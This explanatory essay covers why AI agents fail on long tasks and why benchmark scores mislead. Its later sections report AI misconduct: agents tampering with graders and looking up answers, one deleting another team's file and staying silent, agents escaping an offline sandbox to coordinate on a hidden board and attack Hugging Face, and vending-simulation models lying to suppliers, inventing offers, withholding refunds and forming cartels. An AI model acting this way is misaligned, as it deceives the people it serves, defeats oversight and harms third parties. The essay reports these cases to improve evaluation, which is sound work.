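Running the vending machine for a simulated year would take a person only about 27 hours, based on the one beginner who played the 2025 version and got through 67 simulated days in five hours. That doesn't mean an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 50% chance of running the shop well. Much of the work repeats from day to day, so by METR's rule about the 1,000 maths problems, part of the year is a short task done many times. There is also no fixed balance that counts as success, so a tester who wanted to put the shop on METR's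 scale would have to choose one, such as $5,000, and time the people who reached it.

A business owner also has to choose subgoals, which METR's software tasks mostly supply. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A shop owner would make a similar mistake by spending a month attracting more visitors to the shop's website when existing visitors aren't buying anything.

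The tasks behind METR's earlier horizons also include no extended exchanges with people, though METR notes that most projects lasting months require people to work together. So its horizons provide hardly any evidence about whether an agent would bargain well with a wholesaler, calm an angry customer, or ask the owner how much of the money it may risk.

The largest difference may be in the feedback. An agent repairing a program can often run the tests and see within seconds whether the repair worked. Suppose a shop sells an average of ten bottles of water a day, and a higher price will cut this to nine. If customers come independently of one another, daily sales vary by about three bottles by chance, enough to hide the drop. For the drop to be twice its standard error (the typical error due to chance), the agent would need about 76 days of sales at each price. Over those five months the weather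 would change, which could also affect sales.

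## How errors build up over a long task

METR's horizons show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and the simplest explanation is that longer tasks give them more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

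Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation around. If p is the accuracy per step, the longest task that an agent can complete with probability s has about H steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. With 99% accuracy per step, it has the same chance on a task of 69 steps, and with 99.9%, on a task of 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the agent able to complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate. Progress on long tasks can therefore be fast even when scores on short tests seem to have levelled off.

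The calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that correct their mistakes. If an agent catches and fixes four out of five, only 0.2% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this on a small scale by altering one step in a model's written reasoning and having the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without correcting it in another 45%. But the test used single questions that the model could already answer, and where the model ignored the error, the altered step may not have mattered.

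The calculation also assumes that a mistake has no effect on later steps. Suppose the first mistake raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. The chance of a flawless run stays at 37%, because nothing changes until the first mistake, but the expected number of mistakes in 100 steps rises from 1 to about 2.5. This matters in a shop, where a bad order costs money but doesn't end the run. In the worst Vending-Bench runs, a misread delivery date led to one bad decision after another.

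### A half-life for agents

The chance of failure can also be modelled per minute instead of per step. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent with a one-day horizon has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. It completes a task one third as long as its horizon about 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. For a 99% chance of success, the task has to be about 1/70 as long as the horizon.

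Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six agents and judged that it matched them about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter, though he didn't compare the two formally. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, close to the predicted third. The curve fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%.

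In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a curve with one more number, k, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

Here t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. A k of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower k means the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of these three values of k when the 50% horizon is the same.

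| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant rate (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| One third | 79% | 70% | 63% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The curve compares different tasks, so it can't establish whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. A falling rate would suggest that the start is the riskiest part, perhaps because an agent that has understood the instructions is likely to finish, while a rising rate would suggest that mistakes pile up. But the rate can seem to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% chance of success per hour and the other half have 50%. Agents then complete 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks, so the failure rate seems to fall from 30% in the first hour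 to 24% in the second.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no curve of this kind, however precise, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Zhao then gave two open models chains of simple sums, with each result feeding into the next, and compared how they did on the same opening steps in shorter and longer chains. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48 steps. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it ended at 48.

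For the Qwen model, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although these added only 144 tokens (word fragments). So a two-day task may be harder from the start than two one-day tasks. The tests used small models doing sums, and nobody knows how large the effect is for agents doing real work.

### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model can carry out a plan it already has. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half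 of its runs.

The models also made more mistakes in later turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even with a correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more wrong answers. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also did worse after a history of mistakes. A language model learns to continue a text in a likely way, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

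Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models did as well at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Ignoring earlier answers works well in this task because the grader checks only whether the model added each new number correctly to the previous total. An agent repairing a program can't do this because it has to build on its earlier work.

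Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and still be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, those figures correspond to about one error in 9,800 steps, one in 1,900 and one in 540. An agent that can run code could add the numbers without error using a short program, but it would still need this skill for steps that are hard to turn into code, such as reading 2,000 supplier emails.

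Later work suggests that reasoning hasn't solved the problem in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed failed attempts at a problem to 11 models before the models tried it. Performance on eight reasoning tasks fell by 10% to 20%, and the new attempts tended to contain errors structurally similar to those in the failed ones. The effect persisted when the models were told that the earlier attempts were wrong, and even when they worked this out themselves. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents running on small models repeat a tool call that they have just seen fail.

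The newest models still do worse as tasks get longer, though it is less clear why. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event causes the next. By 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra's score had fallen to about a fifth of its score on short sequences. It declined much less in OpenAI's own Codex harness, so some of the decline came from outside the model. Someone would need to repeat the invented-history experiment with these newer models to find out whether their own mistakes contribute.

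### Longer versions of the same task

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied task length in more realistic work. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight, even if an agent takes 50 actions trying to do it. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks, and tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

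Success rates held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on web tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks. A constant chance of failure per step would produce a smoother decline, so the later steps may have been harder, or the agents may have lost track of something. The study measures task length in extensions rather than single actions, and one extension can add more actions than another, which also affects the shape of the decline.

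A language model then read the failed runs and sorted the failures into seven types. Four types, which arise while the agent works, made up 72.5% of the failures: disturbances in the environment, misread instructions, planning errors, and early mistakes that carry forward. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, forgotten constraints, and memory limits. The model's labels agreed well with one person's, but the comparison covered only 40 of the study's more than 3,100 runs. The labels also don't establish what caused a failure. If an agent deletes a protected file, the record may not show whether it forgot the rule or planned badly, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one run can involve several types.

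They conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. That seems too pessimistic, because the longest time horizon METR has measured is now more than ten times that of GPT-5, a stronger model from the same family as one they tested.

### Partial credit and checkpoints

An agent that stalls in the first minute gets the same pass-or-fail grade as one that fails only the last check. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides 46 long computer tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or reproducing a published experiment, into subtasks that a program can score. A task's score is the weighted average of its subtask scores, from 0 to 1, and a task counts as solved if it scores at least 0.95.

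The best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks, with 90 minutes for each. Across all models, 6.4% of runs solved their task, and another 62.8% made partial progress that a pass-or-fail grade would not have recorded. In 79% of the unsolved runs, the agent was still working when time ran out. Most weren't close to finishing, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. In another 19%, the agent stopped by itself.

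The second version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 77 tasks, gives agents three hours and records a score every 30 minutes. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks (48.1%) with an average score of 0.69. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 (41.6%), and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third with 17 (22.1%). The results include no Claude models and predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

The checkpoints show which agents benefit from more time. Across all models, 42% of the solutions came after the first hour. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth if the test had stopped then, mainly because each of its steps takes more than two minutes. GPT-6 Astra found 34 of its 36 solutions within the first hour. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at an earlier checkpoint, mostly in games and puzzles where a later move can spoil a good position.

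GPT-6 Astra first announced that it had finished after a median of only seven minutes. The harness checks each announcement and sends the agent back to work if it is wrong. On tasks it never solved, Astra made an average of 24 announcements. Across all models, 92% of announcements came from runs that never succeeded. This figure overstates how often a first announcement is wrong, because one failed run can contribute dozens, but these agents are clearly poor at judging whether their work is complete.

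The two versions also show how much faults in a test can affect its results. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 46 original tasks in the first version, but 14 of 47 nearly identical ones in the second. Extra time probably explains only part of the increase, since the model's average score on those tasks rose only from 0.53 to 0.58 between the first hour and the third. Li and colleagues had also repaired faulty tasks and graders, so those faults may have caused some of the earlier failures.

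### What an agent loses along the way

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can read at once. When a run exceeds that limit, the harness has to drop or summarise older material. In their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues point out that people often confuse the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read, and whether the system keeps information for later. A model with a huge context window may still start every session with no information from the last one, while good notes can let a model with a small window complete a long task.

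The risk of losing information compounds over repeated summaries, just as the risk of error compounds over repeated steps. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent in January never to order from a certain supplier, and the agent rewrites its summary every week. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping the rule, the rule has only a 35% chance of surviving 52 rewrites. A summary can also introduce an error, such as recording an unpaid invoice as paid. Every later summary may then repeat it, and the email that would have corrected it is gone. A file of standing rules that the agent can't rewrite would preserve the supplier rule, but it wouldn't prevent errors like the one about the invoice.

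An agent can also fail to use information that is still in its context. Wang and colleagues count this separately from cases where the information has dropped out of the context. In one of their examples, a user says never to touch the payments part of a database, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index there, although the rule is still in its history. A larger context window wouldn't help this agent, but repeating the rule just before each change might.

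Models seem especially prone to errors when keeping track of a changing quantity. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models process simple items while updating a counter that they wrote down and read back at every step. Extra blocks of text in the context harmed the counter far more than the processing of each item. A shop agent might read each delivery note correctly and still lose count of its stock.

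Clearing the context removes old mistakes, and this helped Sinha and colleagues' models when they weren't reasoning. But *Feedback That Backfires* points out that it also deletes the error message that explains what went wrong. The study's alternative is to keep the message and block the exact call that failed.

### Which ability is missing?

The final score of a failed run can't show whether the agent lacked reasoning, memory, checking or persistence. To find out, a tester has to supply one of these and see whether the result improves.

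| Change to the test | What it suggests if the agent now succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| Give it the failed step as a separate short task, with the necessary facts | The step itself wasn't too hard |
| Give it a good plan | It had trouble planning |
| Show it an accurate list of facts and rules before every step | It had trouble with memory |
| Tell it which checks its work still fails | It had trouble checking its work |
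| Give it more time and make it continue | It gave up early or worked too slowly |
| Restart it halfway from a correct state with a clean history | Earlier mistakes or a crowded context caused the failure |

Zhao's experiment included the last of these changes, starting steps 25 to 48 as a new task from the correct value. The failure rate fell back to that of a short task, so the model could evidently do those steps, but not at the end of a long chain.

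*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two of the other changes on 20 programming projects that take experts more than 16 hours on average.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Feedback from the tests, over three rounds | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| A plan written by people | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| A plan and advice during the work | 50.0% | 61.7% |

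The plan more than doubled the success rate, but this doesn't establish that planning was the agents' main weakness, because feedback on failed tests helped almost as much without any plan. Both kinds of help may make up for the same weakness, since an agent that learns its approach has failed can look for another. A plan written by someone who has solved the project also contains knowledge about it, so the gain doesn't measure planning alone. Even with both a plan and advice, the agents failed more than a third of the time.

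The answer therefore depends on the agent and the task. In Sinha and colleagues' sums, the models could do every step, so their failures show unreliable execution and almost nothing about whether they can solve hard problems. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, giving up too early probably doesn't explain most of GPT-6 Astra's failures, because the harness kept sending it back to work and its scores rose little after the first hour. It was bad at checking its work, but that can't fully explain the failures, since it kept failing after learning that the work was incomplete. It apparently couldn't find the remaining fault. Half of the 24 tasks that no model solved involve finding and repairing faults in an existing program. Working out from the evidence what is still wrong is a form of reasoning, so some failures on long tasks do show a weakness in reasoning.

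Continuing can also cost more than it is worth. At list prices, each solution in the third hour cost about $708, compared with $90 in the first, because every step resends the growing history to the model. Stopping may therefore be sensible for an agent with a limited budget.

In a business simulation, comparing a short run with a long one won't isolate the effect of length, because the best strategy changes too, as may have happened in CEO-Bench's 50-day test. A tester could instead save the simulation's state on day 200 and start two copies from there. One agent would continue with its own history, and the other would get a short, accurate summary of the shop's stock, debts and agreements. If the second agent earned much more over the remaining 165 days, the first agent's history was hurting its performance. If both placed the same bad orders, a better memory wouldn't have prevented them.

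## What makes a benchmark score misleading

Experiments like these work only if the grader reliably distinguishes success from failure, and often it doesn't. In τ-bench, the customer-service test, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. The grader also passes an agent that never replies, because the database is unchanged in that case too.

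### Graders that pass bad work

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In their terms, a benchmark has task validity if agents with the ability being tested can complete each task and agents without it can't. It has outcome validity if the grader passes a run exactly when the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on task validity, and seven fell short on outcome validity.

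To meet these conditions, their checklist says designers should clear out leftover data between tasks, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and write a program that solves each task to prove it is possible. Designers should also look for odd patterns in the results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

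The fault in τ-bench makes even a decent score hard to interpret. An agent that passes 60% of the airline tasks may have passed all the impossible ones by doing too little and only 35% of the rest, or it may have failed all the impossible ones and passed 97% of the rest. Reporting separate scores for the two groups would distinguish these cases.

Tests of code can also be too weak to catch mistakes. In SWE-bench Verified, a repair counts as correct if the program then passes a set of tests. Earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with a wrong repair. Even this small share was enough to make 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard wrong, presumably because neighbouring agents had very similar scores. Other benchmarks had larger errors.

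| Benchmark | Task | Fault | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agents could replace the hidden tests with one that always passes | Up to 100% with no task done |
| CVE-Bench | Attacking vulnerable websites | A delay command in the log counted as a successful attack, even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics chips | Tests varied the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
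| WebArena | Using websites | The grader accepted padded answers, and empty ones on some tasks | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

An agent could have reached the SWE-Lancer figure by cheating, but the figure doesn't show that any agent did. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to fix CVE-Bench.

When people or language models do the grading, testers need to know how often two graders agree, but raw agreement can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. If two graders each pass 90% of runs at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the runs. Two real graders with the same pass rate who agree on 85% have achieved only (85 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 17%, of the possible improvement over chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Some of those papers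 may not have needed one, because a fixed program did the grading.

### Harness, settings and cost

Two agents' scores are hard to compare if they come from different harnesses. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks under standard conditions, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. For seven of those benchmarks, nobody had previously tested more than three of the nine models in the same harness. A harness can raise or lower scores. Memory features raised them on ARC-AGI-3, while products designed for programming lowered them on CEO-Bench.

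Testers can't see some differences between the systems they test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with another version without notice and keep the same name, and that resellers may serve a compressed version. The software they used to connect to the models also couldn't turn on GPT-5's reasoning at first. Two testers could therefore publish scores for "GPT-5" after testing different systems.

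Leaving out the cost can make a small gain look more useful than it is. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5 therefore cost about 4.5 times as much per solved task.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve results, either. In most of the comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, telling a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports a similar result from Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, where Claude Opus 4.8 earned more at the "High" setting than at "Max". At "Max", the model wrote about five times as much reasoning, and the harness had to summarise its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the summaries made it forget things. If so, a tester who ran only the maximum setting would have underestimated the model.

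### Tasks that leak

A score is also too high if the model has already seen the answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but the model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. People often publish detailed explanations of old vulnerabilities, so the model's training data may have included instructions for exploiting them.

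The 61-point drop is probably an upper limit on the effect of leakage, because the new vulnerabilities may be harder. Giving both versions to human experts who hadn't seen either would help separate the two explanations. If they also did much worse on the new version, difficulty would account for part of the drop.

An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents looking up a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, instead of solving its tasks. The effect on a score can be tiny. Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more cases of cheating. But Chen and colleagues conclude in *The Horizon Gap* that weak tests or leaked training data explain a substantial share of the reported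 successes on SWE-bench.

### How cheating raises a score

An agent can reward hack by looking up the answers, tampering with the grader, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, attributes this to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model any method that earns a high reward unless its developers have ruled it out.

Suppose an agent can honestly do 40% of a set of tasks. On the other 60% it cheats half the time, and the grader misses four out of five cheats. Its score is 40% + 60% × 0.5 × 0.8 = 64%, so it ranks above an honest agent that can do 50%. Cheating also helps weak agents more, since they have more tasks to cheat on. An agent that can do only 10% of the tasks and cheats in the same way scores 46%, so the gap between the two cheating agents shrinks from 30 points to 18.

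In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Eastmoney's Chinese news report *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) give some of the other figures.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
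| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A grader that checked only the free space would have given it full marks.

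The order near the top of the table is uncertain because the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be luck. The developer matters less than the headlines suggest, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

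Subtracting these rates from another benchmark's scores would not correct them, because how often a model cheats depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, although such agents rarely did so alone. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". If agents in a benchmark share notes, one cheat could therefore raise many scores, and the runs would no longer be independent.

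The most extreme case happened in July 2026, during the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym. Faisal reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic grader. Eastmoney adds that they attacked Hugging Face to look for answers. This took a lot of planning and coordination, so a score that comes from cheating can still involve real ability, but it isn't evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure.

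### Profit from misconduct

In Vending-Bench, an agent can raise its balance by lying, and the final balance doesn't record how it earned the money. At the end of a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and wrote that it had saved hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World. It also got a 40% discount after telling a supplier that it bought 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it was buying from others too. To get even lower prices, it quoted offers from other distributors, which Andon Labs found it had made up, Inc. reports.

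The refunds can explain only a small part of Opus 4.6's average balance of about $8,000. The supplier discount could matter much more. If a bottle sells for $2 and the supplier cuts its price from $1 to 60 cents, the profit per bottle rises by 40%. But an honest agent could have bargained too, so only part of that gain came from lying.

The price-fixing happened in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines at the same location. According to Radio Royal, Opus 4.6 recruited its rivals into a cartel that raised the price of water to $3, and it congratulated itself on the result. It also raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a rival ran short, but that is ordinary business and shouldn't be counted with the price-fixing.

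Reports sometimes mix up the single-player and multiplayer versions of a benchmark. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* attributes Claude Opus 5's $11,182 to lies and broken deals with rivals. That figure is its average balance in the single-player version, where lying to suppliers could have raised the score but there were no rivals to make deals with.

In the Arena, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. Broken truces are an odd measure of misconduct, because breaking an agreement to keep prices high is dishonest towards rivals but good for customers.

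Misconduct doesn't reliably produce a higher balance. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock, and in other simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It still averaged about half as much as Opus 4.7 in the single-player version. Opus 4.8 behaved much better than Opus 4.7 and earned less. Its honesty and its memory problems at the "Max" setting are both possible reasons, and only a comparison that held the memory problems constant could show how much honesty reduced its earnings.

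### Agency, intent and "whatever it takes"

An agent that stops paying refunds to save money is adapting its behaviour to its goal, so its misconduct is some evidence of agency. It isn't evidence of more agency than honest trading, since finding a cheaper supplier also requires adapting. Andon Labs could test for agency by making unpaid refunds reduce later sales and seeing whether the agent starts paying them.

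Ignorance of the rules can't fully explain the misconduct either. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, and later moved towards it anyway. It may still have misjudged what the owner wanted, or it may have understood but given more weight to the score. It is hard to tell which from its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a game. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin, and nobody could have seen the difference while the coin stayed at that end.

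The instructions make the results harder to interpret because they present the score as all the owner wants. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance, and Radio Royal reports that Opus 4.6's instructions said to do whatever it takes. Someone who believes they are playing a game could reasonably read this as permission to bluff, as in poker, but a shop manager who got the same instruction from a real owner would probably still assume that fraud was off limits.

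The instruction probably explains part of the misconduct, but it can't explain why some models behaved much worse than others in the same simulation. Agents can also misbehave under milder wording. Qwen 3.8 sent unsolicited invoices to real strangers after Bottleneck Labs told it only to make as much money as it could. A direct test would be to repeat the Vending-Bench runs with one extra sentence telling the agent to obey the law and pay the refunds it owes. If the misconduct stopped, the agent had probably been following its instructions too literally. An agent that continued would be ignoring the owner's stated wishes, which would be much worse.

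### Agents that recognise a simulation

An agent may also behave differently because it knows that its customers don't exist. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the Opus 5 test knew they were in a simulation. Lying to a program harms nobody, so this knowledge could make an agent more willing to lie, which could raise its score. This knowledge can also lower a score, as may have happened to Claude Fable 5.2, which recognised the test and ordered too cautiously.

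The invoices and the attack on Hugging Face affected real people and companies, so misconduct in a simulation isn't necessarily harmless role-play. If an agent says it is in a simulation, that doesn't prove the belief changed what it did. A tester could add an obvious clue to half the runs, such as a supplier whose address is "Test Street 1", and compare how many refunds the agent pays with and without it. If the clue makes a large difference, the results are weak evidence of how the agent would treat real customers.

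### Faults that lower a score

Many of the faults described so far make agents look better than they are. Other faults make them look worse, and people are less likely to question a low score when they already expect agents to fail.

Some tasks become impossible after a benchmark's release. OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer through its screen, relies partly on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, lowering one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Since 13 out of 46 is also 28%, the agent must have been able to do practically all of the broken tasks. Tools can also fail, as in WebArena, where limits on how often an agent could contact the websites stopped some agents from finishing.

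Instructions can also make an agent withhold answers. AssistantBench asks agents to find information online and tells them not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but didn't answer because it wasn't sure that the information was sufficient. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, no answer earns zero, and the agent is 60% sure. If a wrong answer also earns zero, answering averages 0.6 points, so the agent should answer. If a wrong answer loses two points, answering averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 points, so the agent should not answer. The right choice therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which the instructions should state.

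A short time limit can also make a score misleading. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, most unsuccessful runs were still going at the 90-minute limit. Those results measure what an agent can do in 90 minutes, which may be what a user with a deadline needs to know, but they underestimate what it can do with more time.

Caban argues that faults at different stages multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of what a benchmark should measure, the simulated users 80% and the graders 75%, then the benchmark preserves at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% of it. Caban presents this as a rough bound, not a proof. The bound can't be used to correct a score, because a broken website and a lenient grader push the score in opposite directions and may cancel out.

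### What testers should publish

The reports for all ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues checked omitted something important, and eight didn't mention weaknesses in the benchmark's design. The easiest improvement is to publish a null policy's score, which would have revealed the fault in τ-bench immediately. The next step is to add a rule-based baseline with the same information as the agents, as in AutoVend, to show how much of the score a simple program could earn.

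Testers should also run each agent several times and explain how they measure the spread. Andon Labs lists GPT-6 Astra at $15,515 ± $1,074 and Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094. If the ± figures are standard errors of the averages, the gap is 1.8 times its standard error, and luck could plausibly explain it. If they are standard deviations of the individual runs, the gap is about four times its standard error, and luck is very unlikely to explain it.

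Evaluators also have to read the transcripts. By doing so, Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up answers and booking flights with the wrong credit card. They also found leaked data in a harness from τ-bench's designers and threw out the results from that harness. Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't enough. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that most wouldn't admit it afterwards. Cheating rates for four of the models ranged from 9.1% to 14.1% over 475 runs each.

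Since nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, AISI uses a language model to flag suspicious ones and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the monitor flags 80 of them along with 9 honest runs. People can read all 89. They should also read a random sample of the other 911, because 20 of those involve cheating, and a sample of 100 would probably include about two of the 20.

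Testers should score an agent's results and conduct separately. For Vending-Bench, Andon Labs could subtract the refunds an agent owed from its balance and list its lies to suppliers next to the total. A single combined score would require putting a dollar value on each lie, and shop owners would disagree about that value. With two scores, an owner could choose, for example, between an agent that made $11,000 but lied in every run and one that made $9,000 honestly.

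## Why scores and everyday experience disagree

Even when an agent earns its score without cheating, users may get worse results than the score would lead them to expect. People who judge agents from their own experience can also overrate or underrate them.

### Repairs that pass the tests

The people who maintain a program may refuse a repair that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three large Python projects review 296 repairs written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each repair. They approved only 68% of the 47 human repairs they reviewed, all of which their projects had already accepted, so some of their rejections were a matter of taste or mood.

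METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers approved a model's repairs for 34% of the bugs, the model scored 50%. After this adjustment, the approval rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the reported bug.

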